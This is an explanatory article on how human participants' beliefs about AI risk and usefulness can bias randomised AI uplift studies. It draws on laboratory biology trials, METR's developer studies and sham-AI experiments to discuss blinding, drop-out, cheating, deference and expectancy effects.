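# Participants' beliefs about AI risk as a source of bias in AI uplift studies

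## What uplift studies measure and why participants' beliefs matter

An uplift study compares how well people perform a task with and without access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The difference is the *uplift*. Researchers have studied it in legal work, customer service and programming. Governments and AI developers are particularly interested in tasks relevant to misuse, such as laboratory biology and hacking, because a system that makes novices competent at them could help someone do serious harm.

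Participants in these studies usually know whether they have the AI, and some already have firm opinions about how dangerous it is. Those opinions can affect how hard they work, how they use the tool and what they tell the researchers, so the measured uplift may partly reflect their beliefs. There is little direct evidence of this in uplift studies, and the concern rests mostly on how the studies work and on experience in other fields.

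The word "uplift" suggests that AI access improves performance, but access can also have no effect on performance or reduce it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such studies, avoids the word as a main label for this reason. Most researchers still use it, with the understanding that uplift can be zero or negative.

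### Two arms and a random draw

In the simplest design, researchers divide participants into two *arms*: an AI arm with access to the AI system and a control arm without it. Control participants often keep basic internet access, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. An uplift figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the control arm could use.

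Researchers assign participants to the two arms at random. If participants chose for themselves, people already skilled with AI would tend to pick the AI arm, and the effect of their skill would be mistaken for an effect of the AI. Skill would then be a *confounder*, a factor that influences both who gets the AI and how well they perform. Random assignment makes the two arms alike at the start, apart from chance differences, in skill, motivation and opinions about AI. But it doesn't prevent those opinions from affecting the two arms differently once participants learn which arm they are in.

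The estimate is a subtraction:

uplift = average performance in the AI arm − average performance in the control arm

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the trial, 77 novices had large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) and the internet, and another 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, 4 people in the AI arm (5.2%) and 5 in the control arm (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks, so the measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points. Because only nine people succeeded, that figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the results do not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

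Some participants drop out of a study, and some who are given the AI don't use it. Researchers usually handle this with an *intention-to-treat* comparison, which analyses every participant in the arm they were assigned to, whatever they went on to do. Hong and colleagues kept the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions in their main analysis, and counted them as not having completed the work. On one task, growing cells in culture, 68.8% of the AI arm and 55.3% of the control arm succeeded, a gap just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among only those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the gap was significant. This second comparison may be biased because it includes only people who chose to stay, and the reasons for staying may differ between people who have the AI and people who have been told to manage without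 it.

Under intention-to-treat analysis, a participant who distrusts the AI and never opens it still counts fully as part of the AI arm, which pulls the measured uplift towards zero. This is one reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends intention-to-treat as the main analysis, with a separate estimate for participants who complied with their assignment.

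### Why scorers can be blind and participants cannot

*Blinding* means keeping participants, scorers or analysts from knowing who is in which arm. In a drug trial, control patients can take a pill that looks like the real one. A chatbot has no equivalent placebo, because participants type questions and read answers that either help or don't. Hong and colleagues judged it infeasible to blind their participants for this reason.

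Scorers, unlike participants, can be kept from knowing who had the AI, because they see only what participants hand in. In the same laboratory trial, participants worked under pseudonyms, two coordinators collected the samples, and staff mixed samples from both arms before testing them. Apart from those two coordinators, no investigator, analyst or staff member knew who had the AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon-led study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, had specialists grade participants' written plans without knowing which group had produced them. In computer security, software can do the scoring. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), an experiment on repairing insecure code, ran hidden automated tests once on each final submission, though participants knew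 in which exercises they could use the AI.

Such measures prevent scorers' opinions of AI from affecting how they mark AI-assisted work. They cannot correct for participants who held back effort during the trial, because half-hearted work will still get a low score from an impartial scorer. Describing a trial simply as "blinded" can therefore mislead readers, which is why *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to state separately whether participants, staff, scorers and analysts knew the assignments.

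### Fearing AI, expecting help from it, and wanting a result

Suppose two people with no laboratory experience enrol in an uplift trial on laboratory biology. One is a biosecurity policy specialist who thinks AI is dangerous, and the other is a security engineer who thinks the danger is exaggerated. It does not follow that the specialist will push the measured uplift up and the engineer will push it down, because that prediction conflates three attitudes that need not agree.

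*Risk belief* is how dangerous a participant thinks AI is, either in general or when misused in a specific way. The specialist's risk belief is high, and the engineer's is low.

*Expected uplift* is how much a participant thinks the AI will help on the task in this study. A participant who is more worried about AI risk can expect less uplift. The specialist fears what AI may do in five years, but she thinks laboratory work depends on hands-on skill and expects today's chatbots to be no use to her. The engineer writes code with AI every day and expects it to help him through most of the procedure. He is still less worried than the specialist because he thinks the real obstacles to a biological attack lie elsewhere.

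A *stake in the result* is a participant's wish that the study reach a particular conclusion. Suppose the specialist hopes for a large uplift because she thinks it would lead to stricter safeguards, and the engineer hopes for a small one because safeguards keep blocking his legitimate work. Neither wish follows from their beliefs about AI risk. Another specialist who is just as frightened of AI might want only an accurate number, because she has to advise people using it.

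If the specialist were in the AI arm, her low expected uplift would give her a reason to ask the chatbot very little, which would lower the measured uplift. Her stake would give her a reason to work especially hard, which would raise it. Her belief that AI is dangerous is therefore not enough to predict whether she would move the result, or in which direction. If she did change her effort, her use of the AI or her reporting so that the result moved towards her view, that would be *steering*, whether or not she noticed herself doing it. An *expectancy effect* is a change in performance caused by what participants expect the AI to do, and it requires no wish to move the result. For example, the engineer might persist with a failing step because he trusts the chatbot to find the error.

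Of the three attitudes, expected uplift is the most clearly documented in a real trial. For a companion to the laboratory study, subject specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction) forecast that 27.0% of the AI arm and 12.0% of the control arm would complete the core tasks, an expected uplift of 15 percentage points. Hong and colleagues measured an uplift of −1.4 points. Between the second and the eighth week, participants in the control arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those in the AI arm became less convinced that it was helping. These answers cover only AI's helpfulness, not how dangerous either group thought AI was or what result anyone hoped for.

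### Controlled trials and expert red-team exercises

Much of the public evidence about dangerous capabilities comes from a different kind of test, the *expert red-team exercise*, in which specialists look for ways to misuse an AI system and often judge its danger themselves, usually without a control arm. This method is well suited to finding failures, because one alarming answer proves that the system can produce it. Gupta and colleagues value red-teaming for that purpose, but argue that it cannot by itself show whether access to a model gives a population of non-experts a systematic advantage.

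They also describe internal evaluations at OpenAI and Anthropic in which expert red teams relied on qualitative judgement, without control groups or random assignment. Amazon competes with both companies, and this description should not be taken to cover all their testing, since both have also published reports that mention controlled uplift studies. A red-team exercise can also be a small controlled trial, as when RAND, a US research organisation, randomly assigned 15 "red team" cells to plan a biological attack with or without a language model.

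Participants' beliefs can affect the result of a red-team exercise more directly than that of a controlled trial. If a biosecurity specialist serves on the red team and the outcome is her own rating of the danger, her beliefs about AI risk may shape that rating. In a controlled trial, her beliefs affect the result only if they change someone's measured performance, and they bias the uplift estimate only if they change performance differently in the two arms.

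The results of uplift studies can inform decisions about releasing AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all published frameworks that tie model release to risk thresholds, and Gupta and colleagues report that their findings informed decisions on safeguards and deployment. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, and laws in New York and California call for developers to report safety evaluations publicly. These laws concern evaluations in general, and uplift studies are one kind.

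### What people who run the studies say

The best evidence on how researchers see the problem comes from *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 16 people experienced in running uplift studies. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised trials with at least two arms. Six concerned biology, and seven addressed worst-case misuse in some way.

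The interviewees reported that they often could not blind participants, because working with the AI is explicit, conversational and central to the task. The effect they measured might therefore reflect people's expectations of AI as well as the system's abilities. The interviewees found that blinding scorers or analysts only partly solved this problem. Researchers then had to decide whether to treat behaviour driven by expectation as a confound to minimise and control for, or to accept it as part of how people really use AI.

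Paskov and colleagues place expectancy effects in the middle of a three-level scale, among problems that trials in other fields also face but that the standard remedies do not adequately solve for language models. Their list of solutions supports this placement. Interviewees proposed nine, and the paper matches only one, statistical analysis after the study is over, to expectancy effects. The paper describes the matching as illustrative, so other remedies may well exist.

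These are practitioners' reports, and they contain no estimate of the size of expectancy effects. The sample is small and mostly American, with only one interviewee from an AI company. An earlier version appeared in RAND's working-paper series as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), and RAND warns that papers in the series may not have been peer reviewed. Still, the central observation, that participants can see what they are using, does not depend on a representative sample and also applies to newer models.

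### When expectation belongs in the answer

Whether researchers should remove the influence of participants' expectations depends on what they want to know. In a hypothetical trial, 40% of the AI arm and 30% of the control arm complete a task, an uplift of 10 percentage points. Suppose that if the AI arm had thought the system was mediocre, they would have given up on it sooner and only 34% would have finished.

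A developer who wants to know whether this model is more capable than its predecessor should worry about the 6 points that come from its reputation, since a less famous model with identical abilities might have scored an uplift of 4. Reputation is also a problem for a threshold test like that of Gupta and colleagues, which concerns the advantage attributable to the model, because a system could cross the threshold on reputation alone. A government that wants to know what will happen when the public gets the model has reason to keep the full 10, provided that the public shares the participants' confidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a pilot study, takes a similar position. It argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing for a single yes-or-no answer, and on that view they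 should also describe the effects of trust and distrust.

One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that studies conflate how well people use AI now with how well they would use it a few years after a model's release. The biosecurity specialist, who hardly consults the chatbot because she expects nothing from it, may represent today's sceptical users fairly well, but her results are a poor guide to how the same users would perform once they had learnt what it can do.

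A stake in the result is different, because people who misuse AI outside a study want the task to succeed and have no study to influence. If the engineer works slowly in the AI arm so that AI will look harmless, his slowness distorts the answer to both the developer's question and the government's. Researchers should aim to measure *good-faith uplift*, the uplift they would find if every participant tried to succeed whichever arm they were in. Participants' expectations can still affect good-faith uplift, since a person who tries hard but expects no help from the AI may never ask it the question that would have helped.

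## Tracing how a belief can change the measured uplift

A belief can distort the measured uplift by making the people in the AI arm different from those in the control arm, or by making similar people behave differently depending on their arm. Random assignment addresses only the first problem.

### When belief is a confounder

Risk belief can be a confounder in the strict sense when people choose for themselves whether to use AI. In an invented example, AI adds 10 percentage points to everyone's chance of success. Many of the people who worry about AI risk are trained biologists, so without AI, worried people would succeed 40% of the time and everyone else 20%. Worried people also tend to avoid AI, and they make up 80% of non-users but only 20% of users. Non-users then succeed 36% of the time and users 34%, so AI appears to lower the success rate slightly even though it helps everyone.

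A researcher who knew what each person believed could correct this by comparing users with non-users who share the same belief. Worried users succeed 50% of the time and worried non-users 40%, while unworried users succeed 30% of the time and unworried non-users 20%. Both comparisons recover the 10-point uplift.

Random assignment should make the correction unnecessary, except for chance differences between the arms, which can be large in small trials. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on laboratory studies as rare and often tiny, with pilots of ten people or fewer. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. If most of the alarmed participants in a ten-person study are assigned to the AI arm, belief confounds the result even though the assignment was random.

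Drop-out can bring confounding back into a trial of any size. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, treat it as selection that happens after the treatment is in place, which random assignment does not control. For example, a trial might have 100 people in each arm, of whom 20 would succeed without AI and 30 with it if everyone stayed, an uplift of 10 percentage points. If 20 control participants leave, annoyed at not getting the AI they had looked forward to using, and only 2 of them would have succeeded, the measured uplift depends on how the researchers count them. If the researchers exclude the leavers, 18 of the remaining 80 control participants succeed, or 22.5%, and the uplift shrinks to 7.5 points. If they count the leavers as failures, as Hong and colleagues did in their main analysis, the control rate is 18% and the uplift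 grows to 12 points.

Randomisation is still worth having. *A Critical Assessment of Our Assumptions*, a later chapter of the textbook by Shadish and colleagues, cites evidence that randomised experiments with drop-out gave better estimates of effects than non-randomised experiments.

### What random assignment leaves in place

The trial can be drawn as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. When people choose whether to use AI, an arrow runs from belief to AI access. Random assignment removes that arrow because chance alone decides each participant's arm. Another arrow runs from arm to performance, since the AI's answers may help, and this is the effect the researchers want to measure. But participants know which arm they are in, so arrows also run from both arm and belief to effort, and from effort to performance. "Effort" here means everything participants do once they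 know their arm, including how long they work, how much they ask the AI and whether they stay in the trial.

In symbols, effort(arm, belief) is the effort that a participant with a given belief makes in a given arm. Y is how well the participant then performs, which depends on the arm and on the effort:

Y(arm, effort(arm, belief))

The arm appears twice because putting someone in the AI arm changes both the help available to them and, possibly, how they behave. A trial switches both at once:

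measured uplift = average of Y(AI, effort(AI, belief)) − average of Y(control, effort(control, belief))

Good-faith uplift replaces the effort in each arm with the effort of someone who is simply trying to succeed:

good-faith uplift = average of Y(AI, good-faith effort) − average of Y(control, good-faith effort)

The measured uplift equals the good-faith uplift if nobody's effort departs from good faith, or if the departures change average performance by the same number of points in both arms. An equal loss of effort can still change the uplift if it lowers the two success rates by different amounts. Suppose good-faith success on a task is 20% without AI and 30% with it, an uplift of 10 points. If boredom lowers success by 5 points in each arm, the rates fall to 15% and 25% and the uplift is still 10 points. If boredom instead halves everyone's chance of success, the rates fall to 10% and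 15% and the uplift drops to 5 points.

The measured uplift is still correct in one sense. Cook and Shadish (1994), in *Social Experiments*, recall that the psychologist Donald Campbell, who coined the term "internal validity", used it to ask only whether the treatment as delivered, with all its components, caused the difference. A well-run uplift trial can establish that. It measures the effect, on these participants, of being in the AI arm and knowing it, so a reader would be wrong to credit the whole effect to the AI.

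Hong and colleagues used independent adjudication and registered their statistical analysis plan before they learnt who had been in which arm, but neither precaution prevents a participant's belief from affecting their effort.

### Balanced arms and three different answers

An invented trial shows how far the result can move with no confounding at all. Good-faith success is again 20% without AI and 30% with it, for every participant. Alarmed participants want the study to find a large uplift, so they slacken in the control arm and work unusually hard in the AI arm. Sceptics want a small one and do the opposite. Neutral participants just do the task. (Real people's wishes need not follow their risk beliefs so neatly.)

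| Participants | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 16% | 34% | 18 |
| Neutral | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| Sceptical | 24% | 24% | 0 |

Suppose three research teams run the same trial with different recruits, and each team has exactly the same mix of beliefs about AI risk in both of its arms.

| Alarmed / neutral / sceptical | Control arm | AI arm | Measured uplift in points |
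|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 20% / 40% | 20.0% | 29.2% | 9.2 |
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 17.6% | 32.2% | 14.6 |
| 10% / 20% / 70% | 22.4% | 26.2% | 3.8 |

Each measured uplift is the average of the three groups' uplifts, weighted by their shares of the sample. For the mostly alarmed sample, this is 0.7 × 18 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 14.6. Checking for differences between the arms would not reveal a problem in any of the three trials. More participants would not help either, since a trial ten times the size with the same mix would only estimate 14.6 more precisely.

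Recruiting equal numbers of sceptics and alarmed participants doesn't guarantee the right answer either. The evenly divided sample gives 9.2, which is close but slightly too low, because the alarmed participants add 8 points to their own uplift while the sceptics remove 10 from theirs.

In this example, belief is an *effect modifier*, meaning that the size of the uplift varies with it. Comparing people who share a belief, which corrects for confounding, does not recover the true uplift here. When people chose whether to use AI, comparing worried users with worried non-users gave the true 10 points. In this trial, comparing participants across arms gives 18 points among the alarmed and 0 among the sceptics, because people with the same belief behaved differently depending on which arm they were in.

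Belief can be an effect modifier even if no participant steers the result. Suppose instead that the alarmed participants were practised chatbot users with poor laboratory skills, and the sceptics were experienced technicians who had little use for advice. Everyone could then try their best and still produce the same success rates. The uplifts of 18 and 0 would reflect a real difference in how much the AI helped each group, and it would make sense to ask which group most resembled the people whose misuse worried the researchers. Nobody could distinguish this case from steering using the success rates alone.

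### Effort, rivalry and demoralisation

The most obvious way a belief can affect performance is by changing how hard a participant tries, and trials often leave room for this. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of computer-based biology tasks in which participants could stop once they judged that they were making no progress. A control participant who thought the work hopeless without AI might stop early, while one who wanted to prove that people can manage without it might use all the time allowed.

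Cook and Campbell described two such reactions in a 1979 book, and Shadish and colleagues later carried them forward. In *compensatory rivalry*, people who do not get the treatment try to show that they can do as well as those who do. In *resentful demoralisation*, missing out discourages or angers them so much that they perform worse than they otherwise would. Rivalry tends to shrink the measured difference between the groups and demoralisation tends to exaggerate it, according to Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base*, an online methods textbook.

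The story used to illustrate compensatory rivalry is about automation. A worker put in extra effort to beat a steam drill, won, and died of the overexertion. Laerd Dissertation's *Diffusion (or imitation) of treatments*, a teaching page for students, retells this story from the 1979 book and adds a case closer to an office or laboratory, in which control participants work harder for the length of an experiment because they fear losing their jobs to a new process.

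In the invented trial, the sceptics' 24% without AI resembles rivalry, and the alarmed participants' 16% resembles demoralisation. Participants can react in either way without having an opinion about whether AI is dangerous or wanting the study to reach a particular conclusion. A programmer may try to outperform the AI out of pride, and a novice may lose motivation because he enrolled to try the newest model and was given a search engine. Surprisingly good or bad performance in the control group is therefore weak evidence that participants were trying to influence the result. Both concepts also describe only the control group, whereas participants with a stake in the result can change their effort in the AI arm too.

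Hong and colleagues' control participants became increasingly convinced that AI would have helped them. This could have demoralised some of them, but it does not by itself show that anyone worked less.

### Reliance on the AI

Two people in the AI arm can work equally hard and get very different amounts of help, because one follows the AI's advice and the other second-guesses it. Suppose the AI answers 60% of questions correctly and a participant working alone answers 20%. A participant who adopts the AI's answer on a share *d* of the questions, chosen without regard to whether it is right, scores

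0.6 × *d* + 0.2 × (1 − *d*)

Someone who defers on 10% of the questions scores 24%, someone who defers on 25% scores 30%, and someone who defers on 35% scores 34%. Those are the AI-arm success rates of the sceptical, neutral and alarmed participants in the invented trial, so differences in trust could produce them without any difference in diligence or skill. Where the AI is worse than the person, deference lowers the score.

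Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models' outputs tended to perform better. Models working alone outscored novices who had access to models on most of the tests, for example by 0.49 to 0.25 on a test of molecular biology technique. Among participants with access, 83.1% tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that poor judgement about when to rely on the models may partly explain why the assisted novices did worse. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the assisted novices did better than the models alone, though a few participants had found questions from it posted online.

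The link between deference and scores still does not show that belief changed anyone's performance, because participants decided for themselves how far to trust each answer. Even inside a randomised trial, comparing more and less deferential people has the same weakness as comparing people who chose to use AI with people who chose not to. Participants may have deferred most when several models agreed, and those may have been the questions that models tend to get right. Practised users may also have been better at recognising a good answer. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees regarded skill with AI more generally as a possible confounder, and one expected a complete novice to show little uplift without first spending some months learning to use the tools.

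Deference is also a behaviour that different beliefs can produce. A participant may defer because she thinks the model is brilliant, because she is tired, or because she knows no biology. Risk belief could increase or reduce deference. Someone who fears AI because it seems so capable has reason to follow its advice, while someone who fears it because it makes confident mistakes has reason to check everything. The finding does support the conditional claim that novices' scores would probably suffer if a belief made them trust good advice less.

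### Leaving, cheating and reporting

The best-documented case of participants' beliefs about uplift affecting an AI trial comes from software development. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on a study of 57 experienced open-source developers and more than 800 of their own programming tasks. The developers submitted each task before it was randomly decided whether they could use AI on it. An increased share of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

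Tasks that developers held back before the draw are missing from both sides of the comparison. The comparison is still fair for the tasks they submitted, but they expected AI to help less with those tasks than with the ones they held back. METR concluded that its estimate of the speedup was probably too low. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. This loss is more serious because it removes work from only one side. If the abandoned tasks were the long ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was.

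METR attributes the selection mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI, though it had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour and thinks this contributed. METR reports no sign that developers were trying to influence the finding. They disliked working without a tool they valued, and the resulting selection led METR to call its data an unreliable signal. In a misuse study, a participant who thought AI dangerous might instead leave because she did not want to practise a hazardous task with its help, though METR describes no such case.

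Control participants can also break the rules and use AI in secret, which Shadish and colleagues call *treatment diffusion*. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected much more cheating in these studies than in drug trials, since a control patient usually cannot obtain the drug but anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. Even Zhang and colleagues, who logged every model call on their own platform, could not rule out that participants used models elsewhere. In the invented trial, if a fifth of good-faith control participants cheated and reached the AI arm's success rate, the control rate would rise from 20% to 22% and the uplift would fall from 10 points to 8. The people with most reason to cheat are those who expect most from AI, so the amount of cheating depends partly on whom the researchers recruited. Honest participants in the AI arm can have a similar effect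 by telling friends in the control arm what the AI taught them.

Participants' beliefs can bias the measured uplift when participants report the outcome themselves. METR's developers recorded their own working time, and some found this difficult when they used AI agents, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. A developer convinced that the agent was saving him time might count only the minutes he spent watching it. Participants' ratings of their own success are no more reliable. When Zhang and colleagues' participants said they were 100% confident in an answer, their average accuracy was about 0.45 with AI and 0.35 without. Shadish and colleagues add that self-reports can shift with how much people wanted to be in the treatment group, and that this wish can change once they learn which group they are in. Automated or blind scoring of finished work removes this source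 of bias.

Several of these influences can act on one person at once, as with the biosecurity specialist who expected little from the chatbot but hoped for a large uplift. Shadish and colleagues observe that when several sources of bias combine, the net effect depends on the direction and size of each and is rarely easy to estimate.

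## Judging how large the distortion could be

In the invented trial above, participants who steered could make a true uplift of 10 percentage points appear as large as 14.6 or as small as 3.8. Those figures only illustrate the mechanism, and real participants might distort the result much less. To judge the likely size, we need experiments that measured or changed people's beliefs and then recorded how well they performed. These range from a randomised trial with real AI tools to online surveys that take a few minutes. The less an experiment resembles an uplift trial, the weaker its evidence about the size of the distortion.

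### METR's first trial with software developers

The closest evidence comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial that METR ran before the larger developer study described above. In the trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. A typical task took about two hours. Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet language models.

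The developers forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. But AI had increased their working time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 39%. Outside forecasters were further off. The 34 economics experts predicted a 39% reduction, and the 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

Almost everyone involved in this trial expected a large benefit, but the result was a slowdown. If expecting help were enough to create a large measured uplift, one should have appeared here. The slowdown itself is weak evidence about AI today, because much stronger tools have since replaced the ones in the trial.

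The developers' expectations may still have had an effect. The trial had no comparison group of developers who expected little from AI, so nobody knows how they would have done. Becker and colleagues suspect that optimism made the slowdown worse. The developers were free to ignore the AI even on tasks where they could use it, so the slowdown should have disappeared if they had noticed it and stopped using the AI, but developers who wrongly believed that the AI was saving them time had no reason to stop. On this account, high expected uplift lowered the measured uplift because it led people to rely on a tool that was worse at the work than they were. In a biology trial with novices, the same optimism could raise the measured uplift if the AI knows more than they do.

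Some developers also said that taking part in the experiment led them to use AI more than was productive. Those who experimented with AI, or used it as much as possible, slowed down somewhat more than those who used it normally, but the groups were too small to conclude much from the difference.

The developers' beliefs in this trial also distorted their final estimate of the overall effect but barely affected their records of individual tasks. They logged their own working time, which optimism could have distorted, so METR checked the logs against screen recordings. On the tasks with usable recordings, the logs showed a slowdown of 24% and the length of the recordings showed 25%. At the end of the trial, the same developers misjudged the overall effect by 39 percentage points.

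Expert red-team exercises could be distorted in the same way, because a specialist's overall judgement of how much the AI helped is much more like the developers' final estimate than like their time logs. Time logs may not stay reliable either, since METR's later participants had trouble recording their time once they worked with AI agents.

Drop-out had little effect on the results of this first trial. Developers failed to complete seven tasks assigned to be done without AI and six assigned to be done with it, and those who completed every task were still 21% slower with AI. One developer said afterwards that he would be unlikely to take part again, because he didn't want to give up AI on half of his work. By the time of the follow-up, that attitude had become common enough for METR to call its new data unreliable. METR used much the same design both times, but drop-out became a serious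 problem as developers came to expect more from AI, so an estimate of the distortion from one year may not hold in the next.

### Did the people who expected more help get more?

Developers were much too optimistic about AI overall, but they correctly predicted on which tasks it would do relatively well. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they forecast that it would save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown grew steadily as the forecast saving shrank. This pattern, which is not visible in the averages, at first looks like an expectancy effect.

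Developers may have put more care into using AI when they expected it to help, or they may have been able to tell in advance which tasks suited it. The trial cannot separate these explanations, because the forecasts weren't randomly assigned, but the second seems more likely. The developers knew their tasks well, and their forecasts of how long a task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They also reported that AI helped most on unfamiliar work, which they could recognize before starting, and the slowdown was larger on kinds of tasks they had often done before.

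The same ambiguity would arise in a misuse trial. A correlation between expected and measured uplift cannot show how much of the uplift was caused by participants' expectations, because people who expect more from a chatbot may simply know that they are good at using one.

In METR's trial, as in a misuse trial, people used a real AI, knew when they had it, and worked for hours on difficult problems with a concrete outcome. But METR's participants were experts working on their own code, so the AI had less to teach them. Each developer also worked both with and without AI, which leaves less room for resentful demoralisation than in a laboratory trial, where control participants go without AI for the whole study.

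In its recruitment material, METR told developers that it wanted to know when AI might greatly speed up AI research and set off a feedback loop. A developer who worried about that prospect could have wanted the study to produce a particular result. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, but participants' views about AI risk were not among them.

### Sham AI

In METR's trial, the developers' expectations and the tools' real abilities acted together. In sham-AI experiments, researchers separate the two by telling participants that an AI is helping them when there is no AI. A difference in performance too large to be chance should then come from the participants' beliefs. The two best-known experiments date from 2022 and 2023, when working with AI was still new to most people. A 2026 study provides a more recent check.

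Kosch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people online to unscramble words. In the first experiment, with 255 participants in the analysis, one group was told that the puzzles would not adapt to them. A second group was told that the difficulty would adapt to their mistakes, and a third that an AI would adapt it by analysing their heart rate and facial expressions through their webcam. But all three groups got the same 20 puzzles. The first group solved 70.6% of them, the second 71.1% and the third 67.6%. Neither the second nor the third group differed significantly from the first.

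That experiment was a weak test of the webcam AI because the description of the AI did not reliably raise people's expectations. The second experiment fixed this by having each of 75 participants do puzzles both with and without the supposed AI. Before each round of 40 puzzles, they predicted how many they would solve, and they predicted about three more with the AI. They solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without it. A statistical comparison favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by 7.7 to 1.

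This is good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a moderate one. The published test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 5 percentage points worse with the sham AI to about 6 points better. If the true uplift in a misuse trial were 10 points, an expectancy effect of 5 points would seriously distort the estimate, and this experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

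In Kosch and colleagues' second experiment, people who expected a bigger advantage from the AI also tended to do relatively better with it. The correlation was 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation between people. This might be an expectancy effect that doesn't show up in the averages. But participants made one of their two predictions after doing a round of puzzles, so some may have been predicting from experience.

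*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) did find a difference in measured performance. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and then chose which of two letters it had been. They did this 200 times with an on-screen message that an AI was adjusting the pace to their stress levels, and 200 times with a message that the AI was off. Among the 58 people in the performance analysis, responses took an average of 604 milliseconds with the sham AI and 611 without it, and accuracy was 90.1% with it and 89.4% without it.

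The difference in speed was statistically reliable but only about 1%. Practice had a larger effect, making people 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Belief may not have caused the gain at all. When the researchers revealed the deception and asked participants whether they had believed in the AI, 10 of 64 said no and another 27 said they had been partly suspicious. The gain was no smaller among the doubters. If belief had caused it, the doubters should have gained less, unless they were only claiming in hindsight to have seen through the trick.

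This experiment also comes closest to changing something like risk belief. Half the participants read that the AI had lowered other users' performance and raised their stress, and that it was unreliable and "risky" to use in the real world, but they still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up with 90 people, those who had to pass a comprehension test on the negative description no longer expected more correct answers with the AI, but they still expected to be faster and to do better overall. The follow-up did not measure actual performance. The description warned that the AI would work badly, which is very different from warning that someone would use it to cause harm. Even so, the result fits the earlier distinction between fearing an AI and expecting it to be useless.

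In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and asked them to click on targets as quickly and accurately as they could. In one round the students believed that AI was predicting and smoothing their movements, and in another that it was also reading their pulse and sweat through a sensor. Their expected performance rose sharply, but their actual performance hardly changed. None of the students suspected a deception, even when the interviewer raised the possibility, and several described the "AI" mouse as smoother or faster. The study was too small to detect an effect smaller than medium-sized, so it cannot exclude a difference as small as the one Kloft and colleagues found.

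| Experiment | People analysed | Expectation, sham AI against none | Performance, sham AI against none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment | 75 | 24.4 against 21.1 puzzles solved out of 40 | 61.2% against 60.8% correct |
| Kloft and colleagues | 58 for performance | Better with AI, even after a negative description | 604 against 611 milliseconds; 90.1% against 89.4% correct |
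| von Felten and colleagues | 28 | 5.6 against 3.6 on a 7-point scale | 5.6 against 5.5 bits per second, a combined measure of speed and accuracy |

Von Felten and colleagues describe the wider research on sham AI as similarly mixed, with some studies reporting faster reactions and others finding no objective improvement. Across studies, people consistently expect to do better, and often feel afterwards that they did.

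In these experiments, simply feeling supported by an AI did not seem to make people much better at an objectively scored task, which is reassuring about one way belief could affect an uplift trial. But the tasks were short and repetitive. The letter task took about 17 minutes, whereas Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial ran for eight weeks, giving participants many more chances to lose heart, skip a session or put in extra hours. A small difference in motivation that has no effect on a word puzzle might affect whether someone repeats a failed procedure for the fourth time.

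Sham AI also gives no advice for participants to follow too much or too little. In a real trial, belief may have its main effect by changing how much participants rely on the AI. An experiment without a working AI cannot detect that effect, however many people take part.

### Patients who get the treatment they wanted

Medical trials fill part of this gap because they last longer and use treatments that work. Many also share the main difficulty of uplift trials, which is that participants know which group they are in. A patient assigned to physiotherapy instead of surgery, for example, knows which treatment they received. Some researchers ask patients before the random draw which treatment they would prefer, then compare those who got it with those who did not.

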